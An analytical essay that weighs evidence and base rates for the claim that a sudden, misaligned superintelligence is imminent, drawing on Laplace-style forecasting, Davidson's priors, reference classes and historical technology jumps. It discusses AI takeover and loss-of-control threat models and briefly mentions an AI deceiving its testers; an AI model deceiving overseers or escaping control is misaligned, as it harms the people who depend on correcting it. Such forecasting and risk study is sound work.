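# Base rates and evidence for the claim that a sudden, unfriendly superintelligence is imminent

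## What the claim says and what counts as evidence for it

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best people at practically all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. Some researchers and heads of AI companies think that one could appear within a few years, that the takeoff from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence could last months or less, and that the resulting system could have goals whose pursuit would seriously harm humanity. Researchers used to call such a system "unfriendly" and now call it "misaligned".

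Much of the public argument uses the word "singularity", which means different things to different people. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in the summer of 2026 that we are already in it. But Axios also reported that no company has an AI that repeatedly helps build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes a reply from Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, that none of the executives who talk this way has defined the word. He is right, and the problem is old. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007) counted three separate ideas called "singularity" and pointed out that their strong versions tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who holds that smarter-than-human minds make the future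 unpredictable cannot also forecast 2099 by extrapolating today's growth in computing power.

### The four parts of the claim

The claim is true only if four statements are all true: superintelligence is possible, it comes within a few years, it comes suddenly, and it is unfriendly. The probability of the whole is a product:

P(claim) = P(possible) × P(soon, if possible) × P(sudden, if possible and soon) × P(unfriendly, if possible, soon and sudden)

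The figures in this table are an invented illustration and nobody's estimate.

| Part | Statement | Illustrative probability, if every row above is true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build a superintelligence | 95% | 95% |
| Timing | The first one arrives within a few years | 40% | 38% |
| Suddenness | The takeoff lasts months or less | 50% | 19% |
| Unfriendliness | Its goals, if it pursues them, would seriously harm humanity | 40% | 7.6% |

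Suppose a new AI system does so well that the timing figure doubles, from 40% to 80%. The probability of the whole claim also doubles, to about 15%. But the probability that superintelligence arrives soon by a gradual takeoff doubles too, from 19% to 38%, as does the probability that it arrives soon by a sudden one, so the result is not evidence about which kind of takeoff to expect. Similarly, an experiment in which an AI deceives its testers may be evidence about unfriendliness, but not about timing. Even proof that a takeoff will be sudden would not settle whether it will be harmful. Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a rapid takeoff is "not necessarily a bad thing, nor inevitably a good one", because the outcome depends on the AI's goals.

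The parts of the claim depend on one another, so the probability of each has to be conditional on the ones before it. A takeoff of a few weeks gives people less time to find and correct dangerous goals than a takeoff of ten years, so the probability of unfriendliness should probably be higher after a sudden takeoff than after a slow one. *The multiple stage fallacy*, an online essay, illustrates the mistake of ignoring this dependence with the statistician Nate Silver, who had split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets stood at 74%. A candidate who has passed four stages is stronger than people assumed at the start. Long chains also produce low numbers even when each step is likely, since ten steps at 80% each come to 11%.

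The best-known calculation of this type, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), multiplies six conditional probabilities of between 40% and 95%. The result is a probability of about 5% that humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI systems by 2070. Carlsmith called the numbers subjective and unstable. His premises don't require a sudden takeoff, and 2070 is decades away, so the 5% is not an estimate for the sudden, imminent version of the claim. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets his premises beside separate claims about capability, situational awareness (an AI's knowledge that it is an AI, and of whether it is in training or in use), power-seeking and disempowerment, each of which needs its own evidence.

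### From Good to the paper of September 2026

The idea that machines might overtake people is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, found it in a 1951 text by Alan Turing, who concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, proposed how this could happen. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, a forecast reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes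 from Irving John Good’s*. He opened the paper by arguing that the survival of mankind depends on building the machine early, and did not think of it mainly as a threat.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) based his argument on hardware. He put the computing capacity of the human brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, and calculated that the fastest supercomputers would reach those values between 2004 and 2024 if speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months. Allowing time for the software, he made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. He also conceded that the doubling trend had little predictive power more than about fifteen years ahead. His argument concerns whether and when superhuman AI could arrive, and doesn't depend on whether it would be friendly. In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom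 classified takeoffs by length as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), or slow (decades or centuries).

By then, suddenness had become a separate dispute. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, debated it online in an exchange that fills a book. Yudkowsky later reduced the disagreement to the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. If the return is low, self-improvement stalls. If it is slightly above break-even, growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year. If the return is far above break-even, one system can get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky treated this question separately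 from what goals an AI would have, and he listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably can't.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the most prominent recent statement. Alan Chan's 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that squeezes advances "that would otherwise take years into months or less", in contrast to the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years.

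Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems are on track to do most, and possibly all, of the work of AI research and development within a few years, and that this could set off such an acceleration. Better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds still better systems. This loop can run on software alone, because a company can use an improved program almost at once, whereas new chips have to be manufactured. They name four things that work against the loop: ideas get harder to find, computing power and data run short, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time. Their supplement includes a mathematical model of whether the loop would overcome these limits. They describe the evidence that it could as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and they conclude: "Although there remains much uncertainty, AI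 R&D automation might soon trigger one." They don't give a probability.

The paper mainly argues about suddenness, with some material on timing. It defines an explosion by its speed, so one could begin and then run out before reaching superintelligence. Chan and colleagues accept that physical and computational limits must end any acceleration, though nobody knows at what level, and that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally. They list three dangers: people could lose control of AI, its capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt, and a state or company could use it to escape the checks on its own power. The last two don't require an AI with hostile goals, so a reader could accept nearly the whole paper and still doubt that the result would be unfriendly.

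### The rival hypotheses

Evidence for the claim has to favour it over an alternative. Four alternatives matter most, and each leaves out at least one part of the claim.

| Rival | What happens | Part of the claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fast but steady progress | AI keeps improving quickly, without a runaway acceleration | Suddenness, and perhaps timing |
| Plateau | Progress stalls, perhaps near human level | Timing, and in some versions possibility |
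| Sudden takeoff under control | The explosion happens and people keep control of the result | Unfriendliness |
| Sudden takeoff decades away | The explosion happens, but not within a few years | Timing |

Steady progress can be fast, which makes the first rival harder to tell from the claim than it sounds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. This estimate multiplies factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then rounds down. Ten years at that constant rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion without an explosion. According to the report, nobody can say definitively how much capability the extra compute would add.

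The case for a plateau starts with the possibility that each equal step in ability requires exponentially more computing power. If so, an AI working to improve itself would make smaller and smaller gains for the same effort. Genewein and colleagues leave open the possibility that current methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade. They also call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, a strong assumption, because friction in finite systems usually slows such growth into an S-shaped curve. It is unknown at what point AI research would slow in this way.

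Good hoped for a sudden takeoff that stayed under control. Researchers still study that possibility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI research labour compressing decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, and treats AI takeover as one of several challenges. The view that the explosion is real but distant also has a respectable history. Bostrom's forecast window in 1998 ended 35 years later, and Yudkowsky's account of returns on reinvestment doesn't imply any particular date.

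More than one of these rival claims could be true. For example, AI could improve steadily until 2050 and then take off in a month. The claims also leave out some possibilities, such as a gradual takeoff that still ends in disaster, but they cover most of the disagreement among informed people.

### How to weigh a piece of evidence

Arguments about rare events use a few terms from probability, which weather examples can explain. A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases. If it rained in a town on 30 of the last 100 October days, the base rate of rain there in October is 30%. A reference class is the set of past cases someone chooses as comparable. A resident who counts only the October days with a dark sky at breakfast will get a higher base rate from the same records. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of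 evidence. The resident might start from 30% before looking outside. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a named rival claim is true. If a neighbour carries an umbrella on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days, seeing her with one gives a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of rain.

Prior and likelihood ratio combine by multiplication, if one writes the prior as odds:

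odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 30 to 70 become 120 to 70, which is a 63% chance of rain. If the neighbour carries a briefcase every day, the briefcase has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds, however clearly the resident sees it.

An observation is evidence for the claim over a named rival if it is more probable under the claim than under that rival. For example, a record score on a hard examination for AI systems is a good deal more probable if the claim is true than if AI progress has plateaued. However, the score is about as probable under fast but steady progress, so it provides very little evidence for the claim over that rival.

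Sceptical evidence has to pass the same test. The technology executive Robert Szczerba wrote in 2026 that there is "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle", as The Week reported. Chan and colleagues similarly judge that the productivity gains from AI in AI research are not yet large enough to set off an explosion. But the world of 2026 would probably look much like this even if an explosion were going to begin in 2028. The absence of a runaway cycle is therefore strong evidence against the claim that an explosion has already started, but only weak evidence against the claim that one will start soon.

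A steady record is not evidence for or against a coming explosion if it would look the same in either case. Yudkowsky gives a physical example. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. At each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Anyone with only the earlier readings would have expected the count to level off again. Fermi predicted the change because he understood neutrons and had calculated roughly where the threshold lay. Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as an argument that AI will behave in the same way, and he acknowledged that nobody understood comparably well how hard it is to improve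 an intelligent program.

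## Base rates for an event that has never happened

Many forecasters who lack a theory like Fermi's start from the historical record. Dividing past successes by past trials gives superintelligence a base rate of zero, which is useless as a forecast. At the end of 1902, the same calculation would have given powered aeroplanes no chance of flying in 1903, when the Wright brothers flew one. A better rule must assign some probability to events that have never happened and lower it after each failure.

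### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out such a rule by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so the chance of AGI by a given date is roughly an upper limit on the chance of superintelligence by then.

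Suppose that each year of AI research has the same chance, p, of producing AGI, and that nobody knows p. Laplace's starting point is that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Imagine drawing p at random from that range, and then drawing another random number from the same range for each year of research. A year succeeds if its number is lower than p. AI research began in 1956, so there have been 70 years and 70 failures, which means that p is the lowest of 71 random numbers. Any of the 71 was equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability of this was 1 in 71. By the same reasoning, the probability of 73 failures in a row is 1 in 74. The chance that the next three years fail, given that the first 70 did, is therefore 1/74 divided by 1/71, or 71/74. That leaves the chance of AGI within three years:

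1 − 71/74 ≈ 4%

More generally, after n failures the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). This is very nearly m/(n + m), the fraction of all n + m trials that fall in the forecast period. Counting months instead of years hardly changes the answer, because it multiplies both n and m by 12.

Measuring trials by research effort changes the estimate a great deal. Suppose a trial is one researcher working for one year. If the next three years contain as many trials as the field has had since 1956, the same rule gives a chance of about 50%. That would require research effort to grow by 26% a year. Davidson's sources suggested growth of between 3% and 21%. The one he preferred, a count of peer-reviewed papers, showed 11.4%, which gives a three-year chance of about 28%.

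Laplace's rule can therefore produce 4%, 28% or 50% from the same 70 years without success, depending almost entirely on what counts as a trial, which the rule doesn't specify.

A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that announced Davidson's work, gets a similar result by counting people. If the number of people interested in the timing of AI grows exponentially, half of those who take an interest before AGI arrives do so within the last doubling. A random member of that group should therefore expect AGI fairly soon. However, anyone in the field in 1985 could have made the same argument and been misled by it.

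The past record also gives some reason to distrust the 50%. Suppose total research effort has doubled ten times since the early days of the field. If units of effort are the right trials, each doubling had about an even chance of producing AGI, and the probability of ten doublings without it was about 1 in 1,000. If calendar years are the right trials, the probability of 70 years without AGI was 1 in 71. The absence of AGI so far therefore favours calendar years by a likelihood ratio of about 14.

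### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A probability of 1 in 71 is still low because of Laplace's starting point. His rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Davidson objected that everybody knows ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. A forecaster who used the rule in 1956 would have expected AGI within ten years with a probability of 91%, assuming one-year trials. The probability becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

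Davidson kept Laplace's arithmetic but replaced the 50% chance of success on the first trial with a much lower "first-trial probability", based on how hard the project looked before anyone tried. If that probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures is m/(N + n + m − 1). Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. He calls this a semi-informative prior because it uses information about how long comparable projects take but none about how close researchers have come to succeeding.

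His central value was 1/300, and he favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He compared AGI with four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the failures, so he adjusted for this and arrived at a conservative estimate of 1/300.
- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** He assumed that there have been two, which implies a probability below 1/130.
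- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians resolve an open one with a probability of about 1/170 per year.
- **Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** There were about ten of these, and they can't all have had a high chance of arriving soon, so he put the limit at 1/100 or lower.

Davidson considers all of these arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data but probably resemble AGI the least.

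Assuming a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the formula gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2%, for the 16 years to the end of 2036. Laplace's original rule gives 20% for the same period.

The start date matters less than one might expect, because a year in the ancient world saw far less technological progress than a modern one. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2% if every year counts equally. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to between 1% and 7%.

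For trials in research effort, he did not give every researcher-year the same weight. He used a standard economic model in which the level of technology, A, grows according to

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ is less than 1. In this model, a 1% rise in total research effort always raises technology by the same percentage, however much effort came before. Davidson therefore counted each 1% rise as one trial. This makes an enormous difference to the earlier example. If total effort has doubled ten times already, one more doubling in the next three years supplies only an eleventh of all the trials, and Laplace's rule gives about 9% instead of 50%.

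He treated computing power in the same way, using the largest amount that anyone had spent on training a single AI system. His probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036 were:

| What counts as one trial | Low | Central | High | High, with the count starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the computing power of the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

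Davidson's overall estimate was about 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. The 8% is a weighted average over several versions of the model. He set the weights by intuition, then reduced the weight of any version that implied AGI was likely before 2020. In his central case he also began with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible.

Davidson finds that the failures so far are only weak evidence against AGI in the near future, because 64 years of failure reduce a probability of 1/300 per year only to 1/364. In this framework, someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must think that a sensible person in 1956 would have expected the project to take hundreds or thousands of years. Dividing AGI into many separate achievements doesn't help the sceptic either. If the chance of success in the first 100 years stays the same, a version with 100 separate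 parts raises the 4.2% estimate to 6.9%, because success becomes less likely in the early decades and more likely in later ones. The estimate could fall if one also knew that several parts were still missing, but Davidson deliberately left out evidence of that kind.

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual summary by the research institute Epoch AI, presents the framework as a sequence of trials. A comment on the LessWrong copy calls it "useless", arguing that nobody can say what the first trial for AGI would be, let alone give it a probability that is informative about later trials. Davidson doesn't claim that research is a run of independent trials. He also tested a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the two models agreed within a factor of two. He concluded that his results come from his inputs and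 not from the trial structure. That is a fair answer to the comment, but it makes his results depend entirely on inputs that he derived from weak arguments.

Different versions of the model have moved in different directions since 2021. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, down from 4.2%, and a 0.8% chance by the end of 2029. The version based on computing power is harder to update, but Davidson's cautious scenario for it was much too cautious. That scenario had the most expensive training run costing $100 million in 2036, while his aggressive one had it costing $100 billion. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment grows 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, training costs would rise from the $4.6 million that Davidson gives for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to more than $100 million in less than four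 years and $100 billion in about 2031.

Faster growth in computing power means more trials before 2036, but also more past trials that failed. Davidson's figures imply that the computing power of the largest training run grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. Suppose it has since grown by 3.75 times a year (Genewein and colleagues' 2.5 for investment multiplied by their 1.5 for hardware). It would then have grown by another 3.4 factors of ten by 2026, and would grow by 1.7 more in the next three years at the same rate. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of about 7.5% for those three years. Davidson's lower first-trial probabilities would reduce that estimate.

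None of these versions takes into account what AI systems can do. Davidson wrote in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were not nearly as capable as AGI. The error may now be smaller, or the figures may even be too low. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates over five years. They also point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check any of these methods against.

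### Base rates for the harm

Estimates of when AGI will arrive leave open what happens afterwards. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for base rates of the harm. He collected reference classes for two possible results of superhuman AGI. One is human extinction, and the other is the share of the resources now available to people that the AGI would control. He describes the exercise as rough and non-academic. Some of his results for the first fifty years are:

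| Reference class | What he measured | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly superintelligent species | Share of resources it controls | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
| Newly superintelligent species | Share of other species that go extinct because of it | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.94% | 2.78% |
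| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

The top row comes from the common analogy that humans became more intelligent than other animals and took over much of the planet, so a more intelligent AI might do the same to humans. The two means in that row differ by a factor of about 425, although Freitas-Groff computed both from the same estimates.

An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, which for two estimates is the square root. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, and the geometric mean is 0.1%. If the lower estimate falls to 0.00001%, the arithmetic mean stays at 5% while the geometric mean drops to 0.01%. High estimates dominate the arithmetic mean, and very low ones can drag the geometric mean down almost without limit. Freitas-Groff's estimates in the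 top row range from less than one part in ten billion to one half, so the averaging rule matters more than almost anything in the data. (He weighted the estimates and averaged odds instead of probabilities for the geometric mean, which makes little difference when the numbers are small.)

Many of the low estimates result from a decision about which species to count. Humans use about half of the world's land. There are eight species of great ape, and the others have not taken over anything, so Freitas-Groff also divided the human figures by eight, which turns 50% into about 6%. Dividing by the roughly 450 species of primate leaves 0.1%. Both divisions make sense if an advantage in intelligence often leads to little, but not if only humans are a fair comparison for superhuman AI. In support of the first view, Freitas-Groff quotes Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent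 than mice but never controlled the fate of the mice.

He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. If it moved at the pace of a biological species, it would control practically nothing after fifty years, but if its pace depended on the number of computations it performed, fifty years would be enough for the full effect. He gave the two possibilities equal weight, which halved every estimate in the top row. This was an arithmetic average of the full figure and zero, and a geometric average would have made all of those estimates zero.

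Which mean is better depends on what the estimates represent. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean gives the expected share. The geometric mean suits repeated measurements of a single quantity that are each off by some factor. Freitas-Groff's estimates cover land, biomass and the decline of wildlife populations, which are hardly measurements of a single quantity, so the arithmetic mean of 5.99% is easier to defend than the geometric mean of 0.0141%. But 5.99% is an expected share of resources, not the probability of a takeover.

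No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate in the inventions row depends heavily on the prior and on how one counts inventions. Freitas-Groff counted both individual inventions and broad categories of invention, and his estimates range from 0.61% to 6.33%. Counting broad categories gives higher estimates because it leaves fewer cases in which extinction did not occur.

Across all his classes, the prior for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The arithmetic mean is about 4% and the geometric mean is 0.03%. His figures for AI control over resources call for more caution because there is probably an error in the weights. For AI's future share of the economy, he gives an arithmetic mean of 30.5% and a minimum of 34.3%, but a correctly weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it.

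### Reference class tennis

Anyone could add more rows to that table. Superintelligence might belong with sudden jumps in technology or with failed predictions of doom, and each choice would change the estimate. The two sides propose rival reference classes, and neither has a rule for deciding which is better. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", according to *Inside/Outside View*, an online reference page.

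The dispute began with research on planning. Psychologists distinguish an "inside view", a forecast based on the details of the case, from an "outside view", a forecast based on statistics from similar cases. In one experiment, students who visualised how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Imagining the details made the forecasts less accurate, and students who based their forecasts on previous years might well have done better.

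Hanson argued that people should forecast the distant future by finding similar cases instead of visualising what will happen. Yudkowsky (2005) replied on a mailing list, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that the method needs cases that are close to independent and drawn from the same distribution, such as shopping from one year to the next. He thought people choose looser analogies after deciding what the answer should be, and concluded: "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive." Hanson answered that the article they were discussing contained no such requirement for the data.

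In a later essay, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that people use the phrase to stop an argument without nearly enough evidence to justify stopping it. One defence of base rates, in the LessWrong version of the essay and its discussion, is that people usually have reasons for thinking their own case is exceptional, as many did about the dot-com economy. This defence recommends "a wary open mind". The reply is that people also search selectively for a reference class that supports their view. Both points seem right to some extent. A vivid story can mislead in the way a vivid shopping plan does, whether it is about an AI takeover or about engineers solving every problem in time. But using a base rate doesn't remove that risk if forecasters can choose the reference class after seeing the answer it gives.

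Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, responded to a claim that any attempt to understand an AGI takeoff must use the outside view because nobody has ever seen one. He thought this was backwards, since statistics from similar cases would be far more useful if there had been many takeoffs. He also listed methods that people had described to him as an outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a bias by an amount that feels right, and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both this list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term “outside view” involved a reference class.

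Kokotajlo worried that people trust the other methods because of evidence that doesn't support them. The planning experiments support using statistics from similar cases, but not the argument that AI takeover is improbable because it sounds like science fiction. He did not oppose reference classes and said that every method on his lists has its uses, but he wanted people to name the one they were using.

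A critical reviewer of the essay replied that the broad distinction is useful, and that remembering to take an outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgements. The reviewer argued that people also misuse the word "truth", yet nobody proposes to give it up, so it would be enough to ask what a speaker means. Kokotajlo called this more moderate advice very sensible but stood by his original version. Even the moderate advice is hard to follow for a claim as unusual as imminent superintelligence, because someone who says that the outside view makes it unlikely should be able to state the reference class, the number of cases in it and the number of successes.

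Freitas-Groff defends his exercise against the charge of reference class tennis by pointing out that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results still indicates a reasonable range. He also thinks the exercise shows which comparison a forecaster relies on. Reaching a high estimate from his classes requires giving a lot of weight to the effect of humans on other animals. Most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above one half. Anyone with a much higher estimate needs specific evidence about AI. So does anyone who thinks the risk is as low as the risk from asteroids, because asteroids don't pursue goals.

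The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped develop the idea of the outside view, suggested a test in an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). He said that Bent Flyvbjerg, the Oxford expert on the method, would probably advise people to choose several reference classes and compare their statistics. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, but if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking." Freitas-Groff's arithmetic means for extinction differ by a factor of more than a thousand, from 0.005% for known threats to 6.69% for newly superintelligent species.

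## How often technologies have advanced in sudden jumps

Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, but many technologies have improved abruptly, so there is at least some historical evidence on whether one would be sudden. The largest collection of cases is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts expanded until 2020. It covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from building heights to the strength of chess programs.

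### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts measured each advance by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the machine is 95 years ahead. The group called an advance more than ten years ahead a discontinuity, and one more than a hundred years ahead a large discontinuity.

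Many old records are sparse or erratic, so a new data point can easily look like a jump when the earlier trend was never clear. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump departed from a well-established trend, and the group called those that did "robust".

| | More than 10 years ahead | More than 100 years ahead | More than 100 years ahead and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
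| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

The 14 jumps in the last column come from ten events, because some events caused jumps in more than one trend. The events include the building of an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge in New York and the first intercontinental missile.

### Explosives, aeroplanes and a very large ship

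Nuclear weapons were one of the biggest jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives went from about half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier pace of two doublings per thousand years, those 11 further doublings would have taken some 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using fuller data, got about 7,000 years.

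Nuclear weapons do not appear to have brought a sudden jump in explosive energy per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, in 2014 dollars. The same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including a share of the cost of the Manhattan Project. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

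People often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's analogy is to the reaction inside a single pile of uranium, like Fermi's, not to the historical jump in explosive power. That jump came mainly from the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, with no energy source in between. She sees no obvious equivalent gap in AI.

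The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a closer parallel to AI. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at about four times the speed of the fastest one, some 350 years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about the speed that the best liners averaged in 1909, though it couldn't fly 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes improved every year without affecting the Atlantic record, and once they had the range to cross, the record reflected all those years of improvement at once. A similar jump could happen if AI systems got steadily better at most parts of research before they could complete a whole project without help.

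The third case is the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend in British warship size, which had been following a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Ships did not keep growing along that curve. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

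### What the selection of cases does to the rate

About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, but the share among all technologies is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed abrupt. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group gathered around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, partly by asking on social media and offering a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, if 5% of all technological trends contain a large jump, and people are eight times as likely to suggest a trend that has one, then about 30% of the suggested trends will contain a jump. AI Impacts therefore calls its figures something like an upper bound, although it may have missed jumps in trends that it studied only for short periods.

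Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He read about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and judged that 12 had made a "big" jump. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gave him 4 out of 50, or 8%, and he rounded this to 10%. AI Impacts' own work gives the guess some support, since it had measured eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. But eight is a small sample, and Sempere admits that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many.

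Both studies give a rate of about 0.1% per year for a large, robust jump in a given trend or technology. AI Impacts got its figure by averaging the rates of its separate trends. Pooling all the years it studied gives only about 0.02%, but a few trends with thousands of years of poor data heavily influence that figure. At 0.1% per year, the chance of such a jump in the next three years is 0.3%. Sempere thought AI was more prone to jumps than most technologies. He guessed a 30% chance that it was the kind of technology that would ever make one and, if so, a 2% chance of a jump each year. That gives slightly under 2% over three years, but he described the adjustment as unprincipled.

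AI Impacts also separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its job, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features had 73 of the 88 jumps, while the six trends in product performance had two, neither large. This suggests progress is smoother on the things people care about most, though six trends is a small sample.

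### Hanson's growth modes

In a takeoff, progress would jump and then continue at a much faster rate than before. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress had changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year before the first jet-propelled cars, and by 164 miles per hour each year afterwards.

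In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson looked for sudden jumps in the world economy. He fitted three periods, or "modes", of steady exponential growth to estimates of world output over two million years. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains.

| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
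|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

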